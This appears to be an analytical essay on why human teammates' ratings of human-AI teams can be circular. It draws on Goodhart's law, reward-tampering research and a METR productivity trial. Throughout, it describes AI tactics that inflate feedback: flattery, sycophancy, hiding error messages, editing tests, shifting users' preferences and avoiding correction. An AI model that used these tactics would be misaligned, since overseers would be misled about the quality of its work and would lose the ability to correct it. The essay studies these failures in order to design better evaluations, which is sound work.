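# Scoring human-AI teams by the human teammate's own judgement

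## What a team score is and when it becomes circular

Many people, such as programmers using coding assistants and doctors using diagnostic models, now do part of their work with an AI system. Employers, researchers and the companies that sell these systems want to know how well the pair performs. The easiest person to ask is the human teammate, who knows the task and was there throughout. But that person has also spent the session reading what the AI wrote, including its comments on its own work, and this can change their verdict even when the work is the same.

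Suppose a programmer asks a coding assistant for a function that looks up customers by name. The assistant writes one and gives a tidy explanation. The programmer tries it on a few names, sees that it works, accepts the code and gives the session five stars. But the function puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, so an attacker can type a command in place of a name and the database will run it. The assistant's explanation did not mention this, and the programmer did not notice it. The product's log now contains an accepted suggestion and a top rating, which accurately record what he did but not whether the code is secure.

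The *teammate* is the human who works with the AI on the scored task, in this case the programmer. The *true quality* of the result, V, is how well the joint output serves the task's purpose, whatever anyone believes about it. Here V is low even though the score is perfect.

### Centaur evaluations

Most AI benchmarks avoid the problem by testing a model without a human teammate. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argued that machine-learning researchers should make more use of *centaur evaluations*, in which a human and an AI solve the task together. They think benchmarks influence research, and that testing teams would encourage researchers to develop AI that augments people instead of replacing them.

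The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, gives a centaur evaluation three required parts. There is a human, and the designers must settle who may take part and with what training. There is an interface, which fixes what the human and the model can each see and do and how they hand in their work. And there is an explicit scoring rule, which can cover time and computing as well as the outcome. Transcripts of the interaction are optional and help to diagnose failures. The team's performance then takes the form that economists use for the output of a firm:

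$$Y = f_i(K, L)$$

Here *i* is the model, K is the compute budget (for example, in tokens, the chunks of text a language model reads and writes), and L is minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the human alone, and setting L to zero gives the AI alone. The *uplift* is the team's gain over either alone.

K and L are worth keeping in the formula because equally good results can take very different amounts of effort. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) compared travel-planning sessions whose final plans all fell in the top quality band. The sessions ranged from 854 to 60,324 tokens, with the AI's tokens weighted at half the user's because reading is quicker than writing.

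The harder question is who supplies Y. The Stanford page asks for an explicit scoring rule and leaves that open. Suppose the teammate supplies it, as a rating, and suppose for simplicity that the parts of a rating add up:

$$Y = V + b + m$$

where *b* is whatever bias people have about their own work and *m* is the extra that comes from the AI's influence on the teammate's opinion. A person working alone gives V₀ + b. The same person working with the AI gives V₁ + b + m. Subtract, and the measured uplift is (V₁ − V₀) + m. Ordinary vanity cancels, provided it is the same in both conditions. The AI's influence does not cancel, because only one of the conditions has an AI in it. In a contest between two models that produce equally good work, the one with the larger *m* wins. And the AI-alone baseline has no value at all under this rule, since with L at zero nobody is there to do the rating.

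A centaur evaluation can avoid this circularity by taking Y from a source other than the human teammate's judgement. *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) did this for programming by scoring code with hidden tests. Its 45 problem templates were meant to defeat an AI working alone, using vague requirements, logic that appears only in a diagram, and undocumented old code, and to be very slow for a human working alone. A template was included only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of 20 versions of it and each of several stronger models solved at most 10% of 10 versions. The AI alone passed 0.67% of the time, the 45 human participants working alone 18.89%, and the same people working with an AI 31.11%, about 12 percentage points higher than without it. The AI-alone figure is low by construction, and models have improved since, so the numbers are a poor guide to today's teams. The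 design is still useful because participants could not raise the pass rate by liking the assistant.

### Where a score can come from

There are four sources to choose from, and the programmer's case could have gone through any of them.

| Source of the score | Examples | The programmer's function |
|---|---|---|
| The teammate's behaviour | Acceptance rate (the share of the AI's suggestions that the teammate accepts); retention (whether accepted output is still in the work after a set time) | Accepted, and still in place a month later |
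| The teammate's statements | Ratings, confidence, estimates of time saved | Five stars |
| Independent ground truth | An answer key, a test suite, a clock, a later outcome | Fails, if someone wrote a test for this attack |
| An external grader | A person or model that scores the output without having helped to produce it | Depends on what the grader looks at |

Software can accurately log what the teammate decided, but the decision may still be wrong. Logged behaviour can therefore seem like harder evidence of the quality of the work than it is. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) sorts the metrics used in studies of AI-assisted decisions, classing acceptance of the model's suggestions as objective and self-rated accuracy and confidence as subjective. That is fair for its purpose, because it lists acceptance as a measure of how far people *rely*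 on the AI. Acceptance is no longer an objective measure when it is used to score how good the work is.

Retention depends somewhat more on how the code actually performs. Code that crashes next week will probably be removed within the month. But retention reflects only the faults that people notice, and a security hole can go unnoticed in a working product for years.

Statements are the easiest to collect. In *HUMAINE*, a framework for comparing chatbots, each participant holds a natural conversation with two anonymous models side by side and then gives feedback on which did better. Anonymity keeps brand names from influencing the verdict, but a model's manner can still influence it. Estimates of time saved are statements too, although they look like measurements. Lai and colleagues saw no subjective measures of efficiency in the studies they reviewed, which usually timed people instead.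 Estimating time saved is harder than it sounds, because the teammate has to imagine how long the job would have taken without the AI.

The choice among the four should depend on the task. Imai and colleagues suggest tests for code, expert ratings where errors could do serious harm (medicine, mental health), and user ratings for services meant to meet the user's goal. For open-ended work that a rubric can capture, they suggest a language model that scores from a written rubric.

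### What makes a score circular

A *circular score* is a team score given by a person whose judgement the AI can influence by means other than the quality of the work. If the AI writes better code, the work's true quality, V, rises, and the rating should rise with it. But the AI can also raise the rating in ways that don't depend on V, such as a confident tone, a long explanation that looks like diligence, praise for the programmer's question, or an accept button that is quicker to press than the code is to check. Together, these influences make up *m* in the formula above.

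In principle, an experimenter can measure *m* directly by holding the work fixed and varying everything else. For example, the experimenter could give two groups of programmers the same flawed function, but include a paragraph for one group assuring them that it is secure. V is the same for both groups, so if assignment is random, any systematic difference between their average ratings must come from something other than V.

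A circular score can still be accurate. If the teammate can easily check the work, and does, their ratings may follow V closely. But circularity removes the guarantee that they will, which matters most once someone begins to select or train models on the score. The score is then subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once it is optimised. The law has four forms, which threaten different metrics in different ways.

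Bringing in a second person does not automatically remove the circularity, because the assistant's prose can influence her judgement too. For example, the programmer might send his function to a colleague who took no part in the session. She reads only the assistant's summary, which describes a clean lookup function that handles all inputs and is ready to merge, and she approves it. Both favourable opinions then have the same cause. Her verdict would have been independent of the assistant's prose if she had ignored the summary and tested the function with hostile inputs.

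The teammate can provide independent evidence if all he does is start a stopwatch or run a test suite that someone else wrote. But a test suite may not be independent if the assistant wrote it along with the code, because tests based on the same misunderstanding as the code will pass.

Imai and colleagues built the separation into their notation by defining quality as a function of the finished artefact alone and cost as a function of the conversation alone, so flattery in the conversation cannot directly affect the quality score. A language model graded quality using a rubric. Two of the authors re-scored a sample by hand, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.68 on one dataset and 0.74 on the other. The design is decent, but it leaves a gap. In one task, participants handed in a chart, the code behind it and a short written interpretation, and an AI that helped write the interpretation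 could influence the grader through it. The hand-scoring does not rule this out, because the human scorers would have read the same persuasive text.

### When the teammate is the authority

Whether a score is circular also depends on what it measures. On some goals, the human teammate can hardly be overruled. If the goal was an enjoyable afternoon, an assistant that was pleasant company has achieved it, and its pleasantness is part of V rather than a way around it. Similarly, the buyer of a birthday poem can judge whether it fits what they had in mind better than an outside expert with a rubric could.

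The teammate can be mistaken about other goals, such as whether the code is correct, whether an attacker can get in, or how long the job took. The programmer's five-star rating may be an accurate report that the session was pleasant and what he wanted. It becomes circular when someone treats it as evidence about security. A single overall rating makes this mistake easy because it doesn't show whether he was rating the session or the code's security.

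Some cases are less clear-cut than these examples. A good itinerary has to suit the traveller's taste and get facts right, such as whether the museum is open on Monday, but the traveller is an authority only on her taste. People disagree about how much the user's verdict should count in mixed cases like this, and there is a serious argument for giving it more weight than outside graders' verdicts.

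### Older names for the fault

Other fields ran into versions of this long before anyone rated a chatbot.

The circular score most closely resembles what personnel psychologists call *criterion contamination*. Suppose a company checks whether its hiring test predicts good work by comparing test scores with supervisors' ratings a year later. If the supervisors have seen the scores, they may rate high scorers more generously, and the test will appear to predict ratings that it partly caused. The usual remedy is to keep the scores from the supervisors. This remedy isn't available for a human-AI team, because the human teammate has to read what the AI writes in order to work with it.

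In diagnostic medicine, this circularity is called *incorporation bias*. Suppose researchers are evaluating a new blood test for heart failure, and an expert panel decides which patients have the condition. If the panel uses the blood test result as part of its evidence, the test is partly compared with itself, and its accuracy comes out too high. The same problem arises when an assistant's code is judged by tests the assistant wrote, or when a study's answer key was drafted with help from the model under evaluation.

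When employees rate both their manager's leadership and their own performance on one questionnaire, the two ratings correlate partly because they come from the same form. A person who is in a good mood, or who likes giving high ratings, will rate both higher. Survey researchers call this *common-method variance*, and the standard reference is a 2003 review by Podsakoff and co-authors. Imai and colleagues cite that review when they explain why they kept user ratings out of their quality score. They wanted to test whether users' sense of a productive session matched the session's actual balance of quality and cost. If they had taken quality from the same survey, they would have been checking users' answers against other answers from the same users. The caution was reasonable, since the various ratings in their data correlated strongly with one another.

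Common-method variance differs slightly from circularity because it doesn't require one person to influence another. The respondent's mood alone can produce it. A circular score can also suffer from it, for instance when a company reports that the staff who find its assistant most useful also feel most productive.

### Metrics proposed for human-AI teams

Advocates of more team evaluations are aware of some of this. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes thirteen metrics under three headings. Team task performance covers outcome quality, efficiency, robustness and innovation. Human-centric outcomes are satisfaction, skill enhancement, cognitive load, trust calibration and agency (the user's sense of control). Collaborative fluency includes shared awareness and recovery from mistakes.

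User-experience questionnaires are an appropriate way to measure satisfaction, because the teammate is the authority on their own satisfaction. The score would be circular only if it were used to measure the quality of the outcome, which the list includes separately.

Trust calibration means relying on the AI when it deserves it, which an acceptance rate alone can't measure. Suppose two teammates each see 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right. One accepts exactly those 80, and the other accepts 60 of the right ones and all 20 of the wrong ones. Both accept 80%, so telling them apart requires an answer key. Kulveit and colleagues sketch a first benchmark that would record both how often participants accept or override suggestions and how often they are correct to do so. It would use real issues from open-source software projects in four conditions: human alone, AI alone, the two together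 live, and the two taking turns. It would measure skill enhancement with problems that participants solve without the AI before and after the session. One proposed sign of code quality is whether reviewers accept the change, but how independent that sign is depends on how the reviewers read the code.

Collecting all this is expensive. Kulveit and colleagues note that the established instruments for trust or mental effort need surveys, trained observers or participants who think aloud, and that none of these would work for a leaderboard with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. A signal computed from usage logs is a tempting substitute. They say that people must know such a signal measures what they claim before optimising against it, particularly if they mean to train AI on the result. They do not regard this as a reason to wait, since good team benchmarks would give people an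 incentive to find ways of improving team performance.

The condition is right, but it doesn't specify what to validate the signal against. If a company finds that its acceptance rates agree with its satisfaction survey, it has compared a teammate's behaviour with the same teammate's statements. An assistant that is good at reassuring people would have raised both. For a goal like correctness, the check has to include at least some work whose quality someone established without relying on the teammate's judgement.

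## Theory: how each form of Goodhart's law applies to each metric

The economist Charles Goodhart stated Goodhart's law in 1975 when writing about British monetary policy. It applies to a company that picks an AI assistant by its users' ratings, or trains one to earn higher ratings, because the company relies on better work to keep getting better ratings.

Scott Garrabrant, an AI safety researcher, argued in the blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* that measures fail under this kind of pressure in at least four ways. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) then gave a simple model of each in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

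### The four forms

In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. A firm that tries twenty assistants for a week and buys the one with the highest average rating has probably chosen one that was both good and lucky, because its users happened to bring easy tasks or be in a generous mood. Its ratings will probably drop next month. Buying it was still the right decision, since a higher rating is evidence of a better assistant. The firm makes a mistake only if it treats the first week's rating as accurate. Garrabrant considers this form the most benign and also the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever the measure and the goal differ at all.

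*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when the highest scores lie outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. Height helps at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. In a human-AI team, a company might notice that assistants with longer explanations tend to write better code. If it makes the explanations long enough, the programmer stops reading them, then stops reading the code, and misses bugs he used to catch. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two possible causes. The company may have fitted a simple rule that was only roughly right for the cases it had seen, or the relationship between the score and the goal may change past some point, as when the programmer stops reading. Garrabrant suggests choosing an option that scores well, but not so well that it is unlike anything the company has experience of.

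In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, sessions with a high acceptance rate might leave fewer bugs behind because good suggestions cause both. If the company then makes the accept button bigger, acceptance rises but the number of bugs doesn't fall. Garrabrant's test for this form is whether the problem disappears when one selects cases that already have a high score instead of causing the score to be high. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a version that doesn't harm the work. If clear task descriptions lead to both good code and ready acceptance, requiring everyone to write them will improve both. But the remaining differences in acceptance will then have less to do with quality, so the acceptance rate becomes a worse measure.

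*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, a vendor whose contract depends on satisfaction scores could have its assistant end every session by congratulating the programmer on his progress. The second party may have had its aims all along, or the incentive may have created them. Manheim and Garrabrant call the latter case a cobra effect, after a perhaps apocryphal story in which British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. An assistant trained on ratings is like the breeders, because its motive comes from the incentive. Garrabrant suggests keeping the metric secret from anyone who might game it, though he doubts this would work against a very capable adversary. Secrecy doesn't help when the metric is also the training signal.

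### Disputes over the categories

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional form isn't Goodhart's law at all, because the law describes a measure that stops working, and the rating is no worse a guide at the top of the range than in the middle. The post would keep the name for failures that go beyond this unavoidable error, but allows that people tend to overestimate how well even a strong correlation holds among extreme cases. The objection to the wording is fair, but a company that forgets about regressional error will still overstate what its best-rated assistant can do.

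The same critic found "adversarial" too broad. It covers executives who inflate their earnings reports to get bonuses, and arguably also badly designed incentives, such as the one behind a navigation agent that learned to walk out of bounds because ending the episode early spared it further penalties. The critic decided to keep the category but wanted to divide it. Manheim, replying under the post, agreed that it was less clear than the others. He pointed to his later work, in which every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, "adversarial" describes who caused a failure, while the other three names describe how it happened.

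The dispute matters here because an AI's persuasiveness fits more than one form of Goodhart's law. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, the metric is the sum of the goal, another cause that the company has ignored, and noise. While nobody manipulates the ignored cause, it can act as extra noise, and the failure is regressional. Once an agent with a reason to raise the metric finds that cause and manipulates it, the failure becomes a cobra effect.

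Training can produce a cobra effect without the agent intending anything. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues separate the incentive to influence people from the intent to do so, and say an incentive exists whenever the behaviour would raise the system's reward in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" more strictly, only for a model that actively manipulates its measure, and describes the models in its experiments as too weak for that.

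The meaning of "regressional" has also changed. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) and *The Compliance Gap* (2026) both apply it to a correlation that breaks down under heavy optimisation, whereas in Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model a higher score always means higher expected quality.

### A score with persuasion in it

A small model shows how much a circular score can still reveal. Let

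$$J = V + P + e$$

where J is the score, V is true quality, P is how persuasive the AI was for reasons unrelated to quality, and *e* is the rater's noise, such as mood or haste. (P is the influence that the earlier formula for uplift called *m*. From here on, *m* is the number of raters.) Measure each term from its own average, and assume that all three are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

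Given a score of J, the best estimate of V is J times V's share of the total variance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the general formula for a reward model, which is trained to predict human preferences. Here the three terms have equal variances, so the estimate is J/3. If a session scores 3, which is roughly the top 4%, about one point probably comes from quality, one from persuasion and one from luck.

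The obvious way to improve matters is to ask more people. If *m* raters all see the same AI output and the company averages their scores, the variance of the noise falls to 1/*m*, but every rater has felt the same persuasion, so P stays as it was. The estimate becomes

$$E[V \mid J] = \frac{J}{2 + 1/m}$$

For graders whom P does not affect at all, it is

$$E[V \mid J] = \frac{J}{1 + 1/m}$$

| Number of raters averaged | Expected quality, persuadable raters | Expected quality, immune graders |
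|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 J | 0.50 J |
| 3 | 0.43 J | 0.75 J |
| 10 | 0.48 J | 0.91 J |
| 100 | just under 0.50 J | 0.99 J |

The persuadable raters never get above one half, however many of them there are. One immune grader already gets there alone.

Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the problem and can hide it. Two persuadable raters' scores correlate at 2/3 because they share both V and P, while two immune graders' scores correlate at only 1/2 because they share only V. A researcher who chose the panel with the higher agreement would therefore choose the persuadable one.

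Garrabrant recommends using one measure to choose and a second, whose error is independent of the first's, to estimate how good the choice was. In this model, the errors must be independent for the estimate to be correct. Sessions that one persuadable rater scored at 3 have a true average quality of 1. A second persuadable rater will give them 2 on average, because the persuasion worked on both raters. A grader immune to persuasion will give them 1 on average, which is correct.

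*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". Here that means dividing the score by three. But to know that three is the right number, the company has to know how much of the variation in scores comes from persuasion. It can learn by comparing raters that V and P together have a variance of 2, but it needs some work of known quality to learn how much of that variance comes from each.

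Treating V and P as independent is a simplification. In practice they may be positively correlated, because clear writing persuades and people who think clearly often write clearly. If the correlation is 0.5, the estimate for one rater rises from 0.33 J to 0.38 J. If it is −0.5, perhaps because an assistant writes its most reassuring prose when it has failed, the estimate drops to 0.25 J.

### What optimisation adds

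The analysis so far covers only choosing among sessions that have already happened. In this model, choosing by score always helps a little, because expected quality rises with J. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* concludes that if quality falls while the score rises, either the noise is distributed differently than the model assumes or another form of Goodhart's law applies.

Training changes the AI instead of choosing among its outputs. Suppose one unit of training effort can raise quality, V, by 1 or persuasion, P, by 3. Training that maximises the score, J, will then put all the effort into persuasion, because it raises the score three times as much. After ten units, the score has risen by 30 and quality hasn't changed. Someone who still divided the rise in score by three to estimate the gain in quality would report a gain of 10.

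The company could easily miss this, because training has raised P by the same amount in every session. Among the new assistant's sessions, the better-rated ones are still better, so if the company rechecks the correlation between ratings and quality, it will find it intact. The ratings are misleading only for comparing the old assistant with the new one, which is what the company needed them for.

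More raters don't help here either, because effort spent on persuasion still raises the score three times as much as effort spent on quality, whether one person judges or a thousand do. A partly resistant judge can help. If a grader counts only a fraction *w* of the persuasion, each unit of effort spent on P raises the score by 3*w*, while each unit spent on V raises it by 1. Once *w* falls below one third, the maximiser switches entirely to quality. So graders don't need to be immune to persuasion, as long as they discount it enough that better work raises the score more.

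Persuasion may also have diminishing returns. Suppose that *x* units of effort spent on it raise P by 3 ln(1 + *x*). The third unit then adds less than the 1 that a unit of effort on quality adds, so a maximiser with ten units puts two into persuasion and eight into quality. A circular score would then waste a fifth of the effort but otherwise be a decent training target. The figures 1 and 3 are invented, and real ones have to come from experiments with models trained on human approval.

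Quality can also fall while the score rises. Deleting a true warning from the assistant's reply might raise P by 3 and lower V by 1, and the net gain of 2 is still more than honest improvement would add. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, in which it does harm. They prove that which one applies depends on the tail of the gap between measure and goal, or how often that gap is huge. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises the result: optimisation stays useful if the goal has the heavier tail, and becomes first useless and then harmful as the gap's tail gets heavier. Normal distributions have thin tails, so the J model gives an optimistic picture of selection. If a few replies are far more persuasive than any reply is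 good, they will fill the top of any ranking by score.

Real training doesn't choose between two levers. It makes some of the answers that a model already gives more common and others rarer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what follows when some of those answers agree with a false belief of the user's. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model towards outputs that people approve of.) Under light training pressure β, the change in the share of agreeing answers is approximately

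$$\beta \; p(1-p)\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}})$$

where *p* is the share of agreeing answers before training and the bracket is the difference in average reward between answers that agree and answers that correct the user. If a model starts out agreeing 40% of the time, agreement earns 0.5 more reward, and β is 0.2, the share rises by 2.4 percentage points. If it starts out agreeing only 2% of the time, the rise is 0.2 points. Training thus does little to a model that already sticks to what it knows whatever the user thinks. Under heavier pressure the averages stop being decisive, because a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh everything else.

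This mechanism can only amplify a bias that the rewards already have. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses in three datasets were somewhat more validating on average, but often in cases where agreement was appropriate. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in several open models and did not find preference training to be the main source.

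### How an AI can move its own feedback

The J model takes P for granted. To see where it comes from, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw *causal influence diagrams*, which show an agent's decisions, its reward and whatever lies between them, with arrows for cause and effect. An agent can gain reward by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its decisions to its reward. For an assistant whose reward is the programmer's rating, there are two such paths:

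$$\text{reply} \to \text{code} \to \text{rating}$$

$$\text{reply} \to \text{programmer's opinion} \to \text{rating}$$

The company wants all improvement to come by the upper path. *Feedback tampering* can happen on the lower path. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines it as influencing the users who train a learned reward model. Everitt and colleagues group it with an agent rewriting its own reward code, because both change the standard by which the agent earns reward. They contrast this with *input tampering*, in which the standard stays the same but is applied to false information. An assistant that convinced the programmer that input checks are old-fashioned would be tampering with feedback, while one that falsely told him the tests had passed would be tampering with input.

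If a path is missing from the diagram, the agent has nothing to gain by that route. The agent may also gain nothing from a path that is present, since the programmer might ignore the assistant's manner completely, so the diagrams can rule out tampering but can't confirm it.

Everitt and colleagues study several ways to close the lower path. One is to have the agent evaluate future results by its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from changing the function later. They illustrate a side effect with a small grid world in which the agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks until the agent meets the user, who corrects the mistake. An agent that evaluates everything by its current rewards and foresees the correction avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A variant that ignores future corrections when it plans does not avoid the user, and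 ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

Another design rewards the agent using the feedback the user would have given if a fixed, harmless policy had acted instead. For the programmer, this means predicting how he would judge the same code after a session with a bland assistant that didn't comment on its own work. In the J model, that prediction is a score without the AI's extra persuasion. Making the prediction requires a reliable account of how people form judgements, and nobody has one for programmers.

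### Judges who see only part of the work

An AI can influence a judge without argument or flattery. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study a judge whose values are fixed and who reasons sensibly but sees only part of what the AI did. The judge forms a belief about the hidden part and rates the AI's behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Training on those ratings favours whatever *looks* best on average.

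Their example is an agent that installs software while a human reads the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6 (because the user also has no message to help fix it), and an installation the agent never attempted 0. When the log is blank, the judge can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt. If she gives a hidden failure probability *p*, she rates the blank log at −6*p*. Suppressing errors doesn't change how successful installations look, so it raises the agent's expected rating whenever *p* is below 5/6, or about 83%.

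Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The judge overestimates the work by more than she would under the best policy, and the AI's apparent performance rises. They call the opposite fault *overjustification*, in which the AI gives up some real value to avoid looking worse than it is. In a second example, a successful installation prints no message, and a suspicious judge assumes that the agent skipped it, so the agent learns to print a long log that she would rather not read. A coding assistant might similarly put ten pages about how carefully it checked before a correct one-line fix.

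They prove that these are the only two possibilities when the same events always produce the same view for the judge. That is, if the policy that looks best to her is not truly one of the best, and the best policy is not among those that look best, then the best-looking policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best one.

The obvious repair is to make training account for what the judge could and couldn't see. In four small simulated tests, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that did so found it in three, though Lang and colleagues regard one of those successes as luck. In other cases, the judge's feedback doesn't contain the missing information. The theory also assumes that the AI never reports on its own actions, but a real human teammate depends on such reports. In *The Compliance Gap*, nine human raters could not reliably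 tell from an AI's text whether it had read files one at a time, as it said it would, or in one batch.

### Preferences that the AI changes

Showing the judge everything would not help if the AI has changed what she wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning so that a person's standards can change during the interaction, including through the AI's actions. In its example, Bob would prefer never to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, showing him conspiracy theories gives a higher total than not showing them from the third step on.

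Each way of choosing whose standards count has a problem. If only Bob's final opinion matters, the system can gain by converting him, even in a single step. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to this case, because raters judge an answer after reading it has already affected them. If only his initial opinion matters, the system may lock him into views he would have outgrown. Making the system look only one step ahead removes some incentives but creates others. For example, it rewards clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. All eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious ones allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to the AI doing nothing, and in Bob's case the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

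A programmer who spends a year with an assistant that never writes tests may come to think of tests as clutter and sincerely give higher ratings. If he is the authority on quality, the J model can't describe this change, because V has no fixed value until someone decides whether to apply his standards from last year or this year.

### Predictions for each metric

Regressional and extremal failures need only someone who picks high scores. Causal failures need someone who acts to raise the score. Adversarial failures need a vendor that gains from the score or a training process that rewards it, and the table counts them whether or not a model plans anything. An employer who only compares two finished assistants by survey can't produce a causal failure, but the assistant they buy may already have an adversarial one, for instance if the vendor trained a suggestion model on acceptance.

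If persuasion matters as much as the J model assumes, experiments should show that an assistant trained on its users' scores gains more on those scores than on any independent measure. Averaging scores from more raters should not close this gap, but hiding the AI's messages from the graders should narrow it. Ratings, confidence and estimates of time saved should be distorted most, and retention somewhat less. If training instead raises both the scores and the independent measures together, then persuading people is harder than serving them well, and circular scores are safer than the theory implies.

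Scoring against independent ground truth avoids P but is still subject to Goodhart's law. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes how pushing for maximum test coverage leads to tests that run every line and check nothing, and how an order to add unit tests can produce tests without the care that normally goes with them. The cells below list failures to look for, not findings.

| Metric | Regressional | Extremal | Causal | Adversarial |
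|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | The assistant with the most accepted suggestions in a short trial had the easiest tasks | The highest rates come from trivial suggestions, such as closing brackets, that nobody refuses | A bigger accept button raises acceptance of the same code | Training on acceptance favours code that looks finished and omits warnings |
| Retention | Faulty code survives because nobody opened the file that month | The code that stays longest is too tangled for anyone to dare remove | A new approval step for deletions keeps bad code in place | An assistant scatters its code across many files, so that removing it is expensive |
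| Ratings | Five stars from a teammate in a good mood | Explanations grow so long that teammates rate them without checking the work | The company asks for a rating only after sessions that went smoothly | An assistant praises the teammate and agrees with their mistakes |
| Confidence | A naturally confident teammate is sure of a wrong answer | The most confident teammates are those who have stopped checking | Removing an "AI can make mistakes" notice raises confidence but not accuracy | Training on confidence gives every answer the same certain tone |
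| Self-estimated time saved | A teammate misremembers how long such jobs used to take | The largest claimed savings come from jobs the teammate has never done alone | Livelier progress messages make the same wait feel shorter | An assistant ends each session by announcing that it saved two hours |
| Independent ground truth | A model passes a small test suite by luck | Full test coverage, reached with tests that check nothing | An order for more unit tests raises the number that pass and fixes no faults | A model edits the tests or writes code that works only on the tested inputs |
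| External graders | A tired grader gives a weak report a high mark | A rubric that rewards citations puts a report with sixty citations and no argument on top | A smarter template raises the marks of unchanged reports | An AI-written summary persuades the grader as it persuaded the teammate |

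## Experiments that compare the teammate's judgement with an independent measure

The most direct way to check a circular score is to also collect a measure that the teammate's opinion can't affect, and compare the two. Researchers have done this for confidence, acceptance, ratings and estimates of time saved.

None of the researchers then trained the assistant to earn higher scores, so if the score and the independent measure disagree, the score was wrong before any optimisation began. Even if they agree, training on the score could still make them diverge. It is also impossible to tell from a disagreement alone whether the AI swayed the teammate or the teammate already held the mistaken belief before the session.

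### Time saved

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The 16 developers finished 246 jobs in total, which took two hours on average.

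Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or finished tasks, and AI can raise both without raising productivity, for instance by writing wordier code. The order of steps here helps avoid this problem, because the developer defined the job before learning whether AI was available.

| Source | Change in time when AI was available |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
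| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

If a job needs 100 minutes without AI, the developers' average estimate would put it at 80 minutes with AI, while the measured effect would put it at 119. The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% more time to 39% more, so the slowdown may have been slight, but a saving of 20% is far outside the interval.

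The measured times also came from the developers, who reported after each job how long they had worked on it, but this hardly makes the measure circular too. Reporting that a job took 100 minutes is close to reading a clock, and the researchers had screen recordings to compare with many of the reports. The developers also judged fairly well which jobs would take longer, and their error was about the effect of AI. Their forecasts for individual jobs correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without.

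The developers already believed AI would save them time before the study began. Their estimate moved by only four points between the forecast and the end of the study, and the outside experts, who hadn't used AI on these jobs, were even further off. A general expectation that AI saves time could explain most of the gap without any persuasion during the sessions. The earlier formula for uplift doesn't remove this effect. Ordinary bias, *b*, cancels because it is the same with and without AI, but an expectation about AI affects only the sessions with AI, so it raises the score however the assistant behaves.

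Working with AI may also have helped developers keep believing that it saved them time. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen. Some said that the work took less effort. Anyone who judges time partly by effort would then remember saving time, though the trial can't confirm that this happened.

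Developers in the trial thought AI sped them up when it slowed them down, so their estimates would mislead a company deciding whether to use an assistant at all. If developers overrate every assistant by the same 39 points, a company can still find the faster of two assistants by asking them. The trial can't show whether the error is constant, because it compared AI only with no AI.

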